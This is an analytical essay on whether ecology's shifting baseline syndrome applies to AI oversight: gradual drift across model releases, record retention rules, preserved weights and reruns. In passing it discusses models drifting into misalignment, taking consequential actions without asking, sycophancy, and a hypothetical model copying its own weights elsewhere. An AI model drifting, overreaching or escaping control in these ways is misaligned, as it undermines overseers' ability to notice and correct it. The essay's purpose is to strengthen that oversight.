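# Where the shifting baseline analogy breaks down for AI systems

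## What is shifting baseline syndrome, and why apply it to AI?

Shifting baseline syndrome is a gradual change in what people accept as normal because they lack memory, experience or knowledge of earlier conditions. The baseline is the earlier state or fixed standard against which someone judges a change. If each new group of observers takes the conditions it first saw as its baseline, each will see only part of a long decline. The idea comes from ecology, but some people now fear a similar problem in artificial intelligence, where developers who judge each model against the last might not notice how much the models have changed over the whole series.

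Daniel Pauly, a fisheries biologist, named the syndrome in his 1995 essay "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". He had observed that fishers and marine scientists tend to treat the fish stocks and mix of species at the start of their own careers as the unaffected state, and to measure later losses from there. By the time the next generation starts work, the stocks have shrunk further, and that generation measures from the smaller stocks. Each generation may describe its own years quite accurately, but the total loss across generations goes unnoticed, and people gradually get used to the loss of species.

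In *Shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2018) applied the idea to the natural environment as a whole. One of their examples is Japan, where old-growth forest dominated the landscape five or ten generations ago. Timber forests and other managed woodland spread with each generation, and by 2000 they had replaced a large part of the old growth. Forest still covers more than 70 percent of the country, so someone who has only known managed forest has little reason to suspect a loss.

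### Two kinds of forgetting

In the 2009 paper "Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation", Sarah Papworth and three colleagues distinguished two ways in which people lose a baseline. Generational amnesia occurs when new observers never knew the earlier state and nobody told them about it, though others may still remember it. A young skipper who thinks a half-empty net is normal shows this kind of amnesia. Personal amnesia occurs when one observer updates what counts as normal and forgets the earlier state, as when a skipper of sixty who used to haul full nets insists that catches were always this small.

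Papworth and colleagues also set two conditions for a case to count as the syndrome. The environment must really have changed, and the changes that people perceive must agree with the biological data. If perceptions then differ by age or experience, people may have generational amnesia. If people wrongly believe that present conditions also held in the past, they may have personal amnesia. The conditions are needed because an age gap may also arise when older people misremember the past and see a decline where little or nothing declined.

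Testing for the syndrome requires historical data, which is often hard to find. Anthropocene Magazine's *Is there an antidote to shifting baseline syndrome* (2020) describes a survey that had such data. The researchers questioned several hundred people in the UK on the numbers of ten kinds of local bird, then checked the answers against historical figures. Younger people were generally worse at recognising the changes, but knowledge and personal experience of nature helped to close the gap. This suggests that the age difference partly reflects knowledge and experience that people can acquire.

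### Why people lose the baseline

Soga and Gaston treat environmental decline as a condition for the syndrome, not as one of the three causes they list, since people could in principle watch a decline and remember all of it.

Soga and Gaston describe missing data as "arguably" the fundamental driver. Most biodiversity monitoring schemes in Europe began late in the twentieth century, when human impacts had already reached more than half their current magnitude, so even an ecologist with all of their data starts from a damaged state. The second cause is a loss of interaction with nature. People, especially children, spend less time in nature than earlier generations did, so they form fewer memories of its condition. The third is a loss of familiarity with nature, since someone who can't tell a warbler from a finch is unlikely to notice that the warblers have gone.

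Of the causes of shifting baseline syndrome, missing data is the one that seems not to apply to AI. A developer can keep a model, along with its test scores and transcripts, from its first day, while no ecologist can go back and count the fish of 1600. But Soga and Gaston concede that even very good evidence has not always persuaded people of a historical trend. Records can also carry the bias themselves. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* (Song, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that the writers of Chinese climate archives had judged the severity of events against recent experience.

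The syndrome does practical harm by affecting the targets people set. Human activity has affected the Dogger Bank, in the North Sea, since before the sixteenth century, and fish there have long been in decline. Yet planners based the conservation targets for its protected area on present-day data alone. In north-central Arizona, where a century without fire had thickened the pine forests, residents living near the forest were less likely to agree to thinning it. The researchers inferred that these residents had grown used to dense stands and had trouble seeing a thinned forest as healthy. Soga and Gaston describe a feedback loop in which tolerance of decline weakens the will to stop it, and further decline then lowers the norm again. This part of the theory had little evidence behind it in 2018, when they knew of no quantitative analysis of how much the syndrome affects policy.

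Shifting baseline syndrome can also occur when conditions improve, because people can forget how bad things were. Ecologists call this "lifting baselines".

### How good the evidence is

Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, tried to establish how common the syndrome is. They found 73 studies, from 30 countries, that compared the perceptions of people of different ages or levels of experience, and drew 77 measures from them. They sorted the measures by the direction of their results. When a measure covered several results, they assigned it a direction only if more than 70 percent of those results agreed, and otherwise classified it as unclear.

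Soga and Gaston could classify 64 of the 77 measures, and the other 13 were unclear. Older people held the higher baseline in 55 measures (86 percent of those classified, 71 percent of the total), and the reverse was true in 9. The pattern was most consistent for the depletion of natural resources, chiefly fish, where it appeared in 22 of 23 measures. For climate change, it appeared in 24 of 31, with another 11 unclear.

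This method, called vote counting, is blunt because it gives a small survey as much weight as a large one, and a trivial age gap as much as a huge one. The gaps vary a great deal. In one Alaskan study, the share of people who perceived worsening water quality and supply was more than 70 percent lower in the younger generations than in the older ones, while in some other studies age made almost no difference. The studies averaged 2.0 on a scale of 5 for quality, which Soga and Gaston class as moderate, and only half examined even one possible confounder, such as gender. Publication bias may have contributed to the fisheries result, since researchers in that field often set out to find an age effect and may not have published when they found none.

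A more serious limit for applying the idea elsewhere is that every study questioned people of different ages at a single moment instead of following a population through time. Researchers therefore have to infer change over time from differences between age groups. This may mislead them, because young and old people can differ in upbringing and circumstances even when the population's overall norms stay the same. Personal amnesia is also nearly impossible to detect this way. An old fisher who has forgotten how large catches used to be gives the same answers as a young one, which shrinks the gap between age groups that the researchers are looking for.

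Most of the papers also lacked precise data on past conditions at their sites, so Soga and Gaston could not tell how much false memories had affected the answers. They doubt the effect was strong, because almost all the studies took place where the environment was deteriorating. That meets Papworth's requirement of a real change, but it does not show whether the changes people reported matched the ones that had happened. The finding that older people tend to hold higher baselines looks solid, but there is much less support for the claim that a society's standards sink over time, which the AI version depends on.

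### The argument carried over to AI

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what the model does with an input. A model version is one particular set of weights, which usually stays fixed after release. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) cites a definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, in which it also stays fixed. An evaluation is a test of how a version behaves or what it can do. An evaluation's result holds only until the next update, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out. A specification is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude.

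Perhaps the closest published statement of the AI worry is *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026). The title phrase comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. It describes how an organisation comes to regard breaches of its own safety norms as normal because they repeatedly don't end in disaster. NASA's engineers had documented erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, for years before the accident, and each flight that survived made the next easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI developers are in the same position, because each generation of models deployed without catastrophe widens the implicit safety baseline for the next and makes stricter standards harder to argue for.

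Their evidence is three well-documented disasters (the others are Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes), and they acknowledge that these cases show how such dynamics operate, not how often they end in failure. The NASA case also differs from Pauly's fisheries because the engineers still knew about the erosion, which was in their own files, but had come to interpret it differently. Standards can slide even among people who know the history, while shifting baseline syndrome in the strict sense covers only cases where that knowledge has been lost.

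In that strict sense the argument about AI goes like this:

1. A developer releases a succession of models, and each differs a little from the one before in some trait that matters, such as the values it favours or how much it does without asking.
2. These small differences mostly go in one direction, so they add up.
3. The people who approve a release compare the new model with the one just before it, and pass it if the difference is small.
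4. They cannot put the first model beside the newest and look at both.
5. The staff and users who knew the first model have left or have forgotten it, and their successors have no account of how it behaved.
6. No standard apart from the models themselves lays down how a model should behave.
7. A large total change can therefore build up without anyone having noticed it or agreed to it.

In Pauly's account, a generation is a generation of observers and lasts a working life. In AI, the word usually refers to models, and one employee may see several generations released and replaced. Staff turnover can still produce generational amnesia, but personal amnesia should matter more in AI than in fisheries because so much of the change happens during one person's time in the job.

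### Two points per release

Suppose a developer measures the percentage of test tasks in which a model takes a consequential step without asking the user first. The figure rises by 2 points with each release, and reviewers object to any change above 5 points.

| Releases after the first model | Change from the predecessor | Change from the first model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
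| 10 | 2 | 20 |

If each new model adds a change of 2 and reviewers tolerate a change of up to 5 in one go, reviewers who compare each model with its predecessor never object, however long the series runs. Reviewers who compare each model with the first one object at the third step, when the total change reaches 6. After ten steps the total is 20, four times what the reviewers say they would tolerate in one go. In general, if each step has size *d* and the tolerance is *t*, reviewers using predecessor comparison object only when *d* > *t*, while those comparing with the first model object at the first step *n* for which *n* × *d* > *t*.

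Memory falls between the two. A reviewer who remembers the model from two releases ago sees a change of 4 points and accepts it, but one who remembers the model from three releases ago sees a change of 6 points and objects. The argument therefore depends on people leaving or forgetting.

A lower tolerance would catch smaller changes, but it would also flag more changes caused by chance. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of open-source chat models on tests of trustworthiness, found that scores moved by 8 points on average between one generation and the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance by a rough calculation. Reviewers who objected to every 2-point change on tests like these would often be reacting to noise. An 8-point change, however, is well above the tolerance in the example, so comparing a model with its predecessor would catch it at once. The argument is about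 traits that change gradually, and many measured traits change in large steps.

A creeping trait must also keep moving in the same direction. If each step of 2 points went up or down at random, ten steps would typically leave the score about 6 points from where it started, not 20. The limited evidence on direction is mixed. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compares how the oldest and newest models in six families from different developers rank a set of values. Among those values, autonomy lost weight in five of the six families, and equity gained weight in five. The second premise predicts roughly this kind of shared movement across competitors, but comparing only the oldest and newest models can't show whether the change was steady.

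Other results don't fit the premise well. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) scored models on deficiencies such as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Across four major-version changes, the newer generation did better on 26 of 30 comparisons. Smaller releases within a generation showed no consistent direction, with the newer model doing better on 12 of 22 comparisons, about what chance would produce. Gradual, unnoticed drift should happen most easily in those small releases, but it did not appear on these traits. The large changes were mostly improvements, so if they shifted people's baselines, they probably raised them.

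A model could drift without anyone's baseline shifting. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis: an AI system that starts out aligned will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if developers select for alignment using "fixed and unreliable metrics". The metrics don't change, but developers correct only the faults they can detect, and the rest accumulate. Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. Their small experiment was inconclusive, with little drift in one model and a rise followed by a fall in another.

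The shifting-baseline argument requires the judge's standard to move along with the model. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) distinguishes intent drift, a shift in an AI agent's priorities over successive updates, from evaluator drift, a change in the criteria someone uses to judge those updates. Either can happen alone, and evaluator drift does not always make people more lenient. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, found that people became harsher over time toward models that had not changed.

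AI overseers supposedly have three advantages over ecologists, each of which would make a different premise false. Exact records of earlier behaviour would rule out premise 5, because newcomers would have an account of the first model even after everyone who knew it had gone. The ability to rerun a frozen model (an earlier version whose weights no longer change) would rule out premise 4, because reviewers could give the first and newest models the same test on the same day. A written specification would rule out premise 6, because it would supply a standard that doesn't depend on how the last model behaved. None of these would rule out premise 3, because a developer can have the records, the old weights and the specification and still compare each new model only with the one before.

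## Do exact records of earlier AI behavior keep the reference point?

European fleets began fishing the Grand Banks of the western Atlantic in the sixteenth century, and nobody had surveyed the cod before then. Thurstan (2022) explains in *The potential of historical ecology to aid understanding of human–ocean interactions* that people had been changing the sea for centuries before scientists began to monitor it, so even basic knowledge of what a marine ecosystem used to look like is often missing. Historical ecologists try to fill the gap with letters, menus, nautical charts and old newspapers. In one of Thurstan's examples, a witness told a parliamentary committee about an oyster bed at the Dudgeon Light, which fishers had found forty years earlier and exhausted within three or four years. Without that testimony, a biologist today might have no reason to think that oysters ever grew there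 in numbers.

An AI developer can avoid this problem. A language model's inputs and outputs are digital, so they can be copied exactly, and the copies will still be identical to the originals in fifty years. The developer can also store the model version, system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), available tools and training settings that produced each output. The ecological equivalent would be a count of every fish on every day since before fishing began. If such an archive exists and people can read it, the premise that newcomers have no account of the first model is false.

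Outside researchers have already used old transcripts in this way. *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran et al., 2026) describes tests from 2021 in which researchers asked an early version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries, then checked whether the summaries kept each text's values. The model recast Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty, while its summaries of United Nations documents stayed closer to the originals. That version of GPT-3 no longer exists, but the team returned to the raw outputs in 2025 and offered them as a baseline for judging how later training affected the values in models' answers.

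During the second round of tests, in July 2021, the team noticed that GPT-3's responses had become much better. The model had apparently changed while its name stayed the same. A transcript records the exact words, but it is a baseline only for the version that produced them, and outsiders do not always know which version that was.

### What developers have to keep

Developers could keep everything, but storage costs money and users have an interest in having their conversations deleted. The law requires developers to keep much less than the complete archive, and each developer decides for itself what else to keep and for how long.

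The most detailed rules are in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to documenting each model they put on the market, updating the documentation when the model changes, and keeping earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. The chapter on safety and security (European Commission, 2025) also commits developers to keeping a detailed description of their evaluations, including the results, for ten years and their files on serious incidents for at least five years. According to the European Commission's page about the code, this second chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies that provide the most advanced models.

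Ten years is long enough to cover many generations of AI models, but a description of an evaluation and a table of results contain much less information than the outputs themselves. The code comes closest to requiring transcripts in its rules for the Model Report, which a developer gives to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any run that materially informs the understanding of a risk, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples let a regulator see what a test looked like, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often a model does something. A behaviour that occurs in 45 percent of outputs will be missing from five random samples about one time in twenty (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05).

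New York initially took a stricter approach. According to the National Law Review, the 2025 version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required developers to record and retain information about their tests, and to keep unredacted copies of their safety protocols for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. The legislature has since repealed the whole article containing these requirements and written a new one, according to the text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

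In the new version, the five-year rule applies to redactions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers may remove information from the documents they publish, for instance to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, if they describe and justify the removal where possible and keep the unredacted information for five years. California's SB 53, which New York was aligning its law with, has the same rule. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature hopes that public trust will benefit from "access to information regarding, and increased awareness of, frontier AI capabilities".

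A duty to keep the full version of a published document preserves only what the document contained. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York requires every frontier developer's release report to include, among other items, the release date, a way to contact the company and the model's intended uses. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and Davis Polk notes that they must also send the state a summary every three months of any such assessments for models in internal use. These documents are useful, but they probably wouldn't tell someone in 2031 how often a 2027 model had overridden its user.

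### Who can read the records

Under the European code, the AI Office sees the Model Report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The public gets only a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Companies that build products on a model receive the current documentation but have no right to earlier versions. Under the transparency chapter, signatories supply the documentation the AI Office requests "in its most up-to-date form", so the office has to ask specifically for earlier versions.

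In the autumn of 2026, METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, got to see some of Anthropic's internal history while investigating how much AI was speeding up research there. METR compared the current pace of improvement with a baseline, the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated the current pace to be roughly twice as fast, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. According to METR's list, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave it access to metrics from several stages of training, figures on computing power, benchmark scores for internal models, forecasts, and interviews with staff.

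According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable commercial motive and arguably a safety motive too. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Outsiders can therefore learn that Anthropic has moved a long way from its earlier pace, but they can do little to check the claim. Checking matters more here than it would for a simple measurement, because METR also reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

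Some redactions matter less to the reader. METR's published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 left out some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, but Sato, answering questions about the evaluation, wrote that none of the redactions had affected the conclusions. However, even a report with no redactions can rely on records that outsiders cannot see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, lists no redactions that needed comment, but it notes that the risk report relied substantially on internal evaluations, internal monitoring and a survey of model use, whose results readers received only in summary.

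### Recorded behaviour and recorded judgement

Records of earlier AI behavior are of two kinds. A transcript records what the model did, while a grade, an incident report or a sentence in a risk assessment records what somebody thought of it at the time, which depended on what that person then regarded as normal. A developer can preserve both kinds exactly, but a preserved grade still reflects the standards of its day, and a later reader may not know what those were unless someone wrote them down.

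For example, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true figure above 2 was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

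METR also interpreted the evidence differently from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could reach its own conclusion because it had the underlying data. Someone who has only the public sentence can't reassess the evidence and has to rely on Anthropic's judgement.

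### Four centuries of floods and droughts

Climate history offers the best test of how much it matters that old judgements contain old baselines. Song and colleagues could compare written accounts of the weather with a physical trace of the same weather.

The written evidence consists of official histories, local gazetteers, diaries and inscriptions from the Yellow River Basin in northern China between 1470 and 1900. From these texts, researchers graded each year at up to 32 sites on a five-step scale from severe dry to severe wet. An entry about summer rains that made the Yellow River overflow and a city collapse counts as severe wet, and "great harvest" counts as normal. They then averaged the grades across sites. The physical evidence comes from tree rings, which reflect how wet or dry a year was and don't depend on human memory. Song and colleagues combined several tree-ring reconstructions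 into one series and divided it into the same five grades to compare it with the written evidence for the 208 years that had usable records.

The two series gave the same grade in only 39 percent of those years, though most of the disagreements were between neighbouring grades. Song and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of years and is based on how often both series rank the same year as wetter. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if they always disagree. The value was 0.19, which means that, ignoring ties, the two series agreed on about 60 percent of pairs.

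They then tested whether the writers had been judging by recent experience. For each year *t* they took the tree-ring value *x* and re-standardised it against the most recent *w* years:

*f*(*t*) = (*x*(*t*) − mean of the last *w* years) / (standard deviation of the last *w* years)

Suppose a year scores −0.5 on the long-run scale, where anything between −1.17 and −0.33 is moderately dry. If the previous 30 years averaged −0.6, with a standard deviation of 1, re-standardising the score against those years gives +0.1, which counts as normal. A writer who had lived through those dry decades might well have called the year normal too. So if writers used a moving baseline, the written grades should match the re-standardised series better than the original one.

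Re-standardisation improved the agreement, but only slightly. Over the whole period, the improvement began to appear as the window approached about 18 years and reached at most 5.37 percent, which takes τ from 0.19 to about 0.20. Much longer windows made the agreement worse than it was without re-standardisation. When Song and colleagues repeated the exercise on overlapping 200-year segments, the useful windows were mostly between 20 and 40 years, the best averaged 33 years, and the maximum gain was 19.65 percent. Thirty-three years is about one human generation and close to life expectancy in the region at the time.

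To see what could produce such a pattern, they built an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple observers follow the same rules. Observers enter the population, record the climate for some decades and die. The further a year departs from an observer's baseline, the more likely the observer is to write it down. Some entries are lost from the shared archive. In one version, observers judge each year against the climate of their own lifetime. Agreement between the simulated archive and the simulated climate is highest with a window of about a generation, as in the real data, and the position of this peak depends almost entirely on how long observers live. In the other version, observers judge each year against the whole shared archive, and the peak disappears.

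The archive exists in both versions of the model, but the generational pattern disappears only when observers use the archive as their baseline. The modellers built personal baselines into the first version, so it is not very surprising that it produced a window about as long as a lifespan. Song and colleagues claim only that generational amnesia is sufficient to produce the pattern, so there may be other causes.

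The evidence has several weaknesses. Tree rings are a noisy measure of rainfall. From 1901 to 2000, when they can be checked against instruments, the correlation was 0.35, so the series accounted for only about 12 percent of the year-to-year variation. The tree rings agreed with the instruments (τ = 0.21) hardly better than with the old writers, and Song and colleagues accept that some of the mismatch may come from errors in the tree-ring series. Choosing the best of many windows also tends to produce some improvement by chance. The people who graded the texts were not blind to the tree-ring series.

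Song and colleagues also examined the years where the two records disagreed. Writers tended to overrate a year that was only slightly wetter or drier than a comparable earlier one, most clearly when the comparison went back two such years. The results were statistically significant in five of the eight categories tested, but one of the five rested on a single pair of years and another on two pairs, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for running eight tests. Still, five out of eight is more than chance would normally produce if the tests are roughly independent.

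Overall, this is modest evidence for a small effect. The texts themselves give it some support, since the writers sometimes explicitly compared conditions with those of earlier years. An entry from October 1746 reports that the Tao River "has risen and swelled more than in previous years". A reader who doesn't know what the river did in those years can't tell from this how high it rose.

### Grades that stay flat while the model changes

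In AI, transcripts take the place of tree rings, though they are far more accurate, and grades take the place of the gazetteer. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the share of test tasks in which a model takes consequential steps without asking rises by 2 percentage points with every release, and that graders mark a step as overreach only if it goes beyond what they have come to expect. If their expectations rise as fast as the model changes, they may mark 3 percent of outputs as overreach in both the first release and the tenth. The grades would then show no change over the ten releases, but anyone could find the 18-point rise by grading all the transcripts again on one day, by one standard.

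Scores from tests with a fixed answer key are safer because they don't depend on what the grader is used to. The same score means the same thing in 2024 and 2027 if the questions and marking haven't changed. The European code requires signatories to describe how they scored each evaluation, so a later reader can at least find out which scores depended on somebody's opinion.

Incident files are more exposed to shifting baselines. The European code requires an analysis of what caused each serious incident, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them, and this is a valuable record of behaviour. But a file exists only if someone first decided that the incident was serious. In New York, a developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred. A fall in the number of reports could mean that models have become safer, or that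 staff have become used to things that would once have alarmed them. Marine historians have a similar problem. Thurstan warns that newspaper reports of sightings and fishing can change because editors' ideas of what is newsworthy have changed, even when fish populations have not.

### What a perfect transcript leaves out

Even if a developer kept every transcript forever and let anyone read them, the record would have a gap, because it would cover only situations that came up in testing or use. Overseers usually want to know the model's disposition, meaning what it would do across a whole range of situations, including rare ones. The transcripts also often contain only one response to each prompt, although the same model can answer differently on another try.

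More logging increases the chance of recording rare behaviour. If a model does something with probability *p* each time a situation comes up, the chance that *n* logged runs of that situation all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A behaviour that occurs on average once in a thousand runs has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a thousand transcripts, and less than a 1 percent chance of being absent from five thousand. But if the situation never came up, *n* is zero, and the logs won't contain the behaviour however carefully they are stored.

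The situations that records cover depend on what people cared about at the time. Old nautical charts show some shallow coral reefs in great detail because ships could run aground on them, while species that nobody ate or sold may hardly appear in the written record even where they were common. Thurstan points out that historical records are a much poorer guide to whether a species was present if it held no cultural interest, or if it was already rare or in decline when the records were written. Records of early language models are probably uneven in the same way. Johnson and colleagues recall that public debate about GPT-3 in 2021 centred on toxicity and bias. Their transcripts show how the model handled foreign values in a summary, but not what it would have done with control of somebody's email account, which is the kind of question people ask about models now.

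Logs of ordinary use cover far more situations than any test, but they are hard to compare across time because users' requests change too. If people mostly asked for poems in one year and mostly gave the model access to their accounts in another, the later logs will contain more consequential actions even if the model's dispositions are the same. An analyst can compare responses to requests that occur in both periods. If nobody made a particular request of the earlier model, the only way to compare is to give that model the request now, if someone has kept its weights.

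## What can be learned by running an earlier model again?

An AI developer that has kept a frozen model can run it again on a test invented years later, whereas an ecologist can't go back to the ocean of 1900 to measure something that nobody measured then. In 2027, for example, the developer could put a 2024 model in charge of a dummy email account and watch whether the model acts without asking, even if nobody thought of checking in 2024.

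The ability to rerun earlier models is the strongest reason to doubt the analogy. Exact records only improve on the archives ecologists already have, but ecologists have no equivalent of a rerun. Reruns also fill the main gap in transcripts, because overseers can set up a situation, repeat it ten thousand times, and change one sentence of the instructions to see whether it matters. When earlier models can be rerun, premise 4 of the shifting-baseline argument, that reviewers cannot compare the first model directly with the newest, is false.

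### How a rerun works

The weights alone do not determine how a model behaves. Anyone who reruns an old model has to reproduce the conditions around it, or at least know how they differ from the original ones:

1. Load the weights of the exact version.
2. Fix the serving settings. These include the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word), the maximum length of an answer and the amount of reasoning the model may do first.
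3. Supply a system prompt.
4. Connect any tools, such as web search, through a scaffold, the software that carries out the model's requests and returns the results.
5. Put the same test items to the old model and the new one.
6. Repeat each item, because answers vary. METR (2026) typically gives a model eight attempts at each of about 230 tasks.
7. Score all the answers by one method, preferably without telling the scorer which model wrote which.

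The right system prompt depends on the question. Running the old model with its original prompt shows what users encountered at the time. Comparing the old and new models under the same prompt comes closer to showing what changed in the weights.

### Who still has the weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025), Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of models it deploys for significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. One reason it gave was that researchers still have a lot to learn from past models, "especially in comparison to their modern counterparts". The commitment does not cover versions that Anthropic neither releases nor uses much internally, although these may include the stage of training at which a trait first appeared.

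A developer can keep a model's weights without keeping the model available to the public. Anthropic retires models because the cost and complexity of serving them grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Its own staff can still rerun a retired model, but outsiders need permission.

Anthropic has experimented with giving people access to a retired model. It retired Claude Opus 3, a model from March 2024, on 5 January 2026, but according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still choose the model on the company's website. Researchers can also apply for access through the API, the interface other software uses to send requests to a model, which they need to rerun it from outside the company. Anthropic intends to grant this access liberally. However, it picked Opus 3 partly because many users and researchers were fond of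 it, and has not committed to doing the same for every model. The models people are fond of may not be the ones overseers most need as a baseline.

OpenAI's deprecation policy mainly sets notice periods. Customers get at least six months' warning before a generally available model shuts down, but may get only two weeks for a preview model. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to leave the standard API on 11 December 2026, along with the reasoning model o3, and two versions of GPT-4o follow on 14 January 2027. A researcher who invents a test in 2027 therefore won't be able to run it on GPT-5 through the standard API. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after these dates, but the policy contains no promise to keep the weights.

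Models with published weights, such as Google's Gemma series, avoid this problem because anyone who has downloaded a version can keep running it, whatever the developer decides later. *The Moving Target* relied on such models for its audit, which covered three generations each of Gemma, Yi, Qwen and Mistral. The audit used five benchmarks, with three wordings of each, for a total of 36,000 scored answers.

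Safety is also an argument against keeping every model. Haggstrom, in *On model weight preservation*, accepts that researchers need old models for comparisons, but imagines a developer discovering after release that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Someone might steal the stored weights, or the model might copy itself elsewhere, so destroying them could be wiser. Storing the weights offline would reduce the risk and keep the baseline. But if developers delete weights for this reason, they will lose some of the models that later overseers would most want to examine.

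### Whether it is the same model

A model may have changed since it was first tested even if its name has not. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The March version told prime numbers from composite ones with 84 percent accuracy, and the June version scored 51 percent on the same questions. Accuracy fell partly because GPT-4 had become less responsive to prompts asking it to reason step by step, so its mathematical ability may have fallen by less than its accuracy did.

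Developers now commonly offer models under two kinds of name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software built on language models, contrasts moving aliases such as "gpt-4o", which may later point to a newer version, with dated snapshots such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", which are supposed to stay fixed. Researchers who use an alias may compare two different models without knowing it. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares tests of GPT-5 from October 2025 with results that the benchmark's creators had obtained through the API in August. Negative behaviours outnumbered positive ones by roughly ten to one in August, but by October the ratio had roughly reversed. Different teams ran the two rounds, which might explain some of the difference, but GPT-4o scored about the same in both.

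Even a dated snapshot may change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment with the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o in which an effect appeared in all eight runs in May 2026 and in none of eight identical runs in June. The researchers checked that they had used the same snapshot and procedure, and concluded that OpenAI must have updated the model silently. They may be right, but a fault in the test software might also produce a result of exactly zero in every run.

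A developer can also alter a model's behaviour without retraining it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes, including a new system prompt, different processors, errors that send requests to misconfigured servers, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save money. Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers sent a model a single token (a word or part of a word), asked for one back, and detected as little as one step of further training from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. But only 23 percent of the reachable services on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, returned those probabilities.

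### The same settings and a different answer

A model can still give different answers when its weights and settings are identical. At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so in theory it should give the same answer every time. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He gave an open Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at the next token, where 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

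The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order of additions inside a model depends on how many requests the server is processing together, which depends on how many other people are using it. The differences are tiny, but they occasionally change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the text. He rewrote the calculations so that the order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the rewritten version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

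*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that the number and type of processors can also change a model's output. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because an early rounding difference can change the rest of a long chain of reasoning. Someone who reruns a 2024 model on 2030 hardware therefore shouldn't expect the same text.

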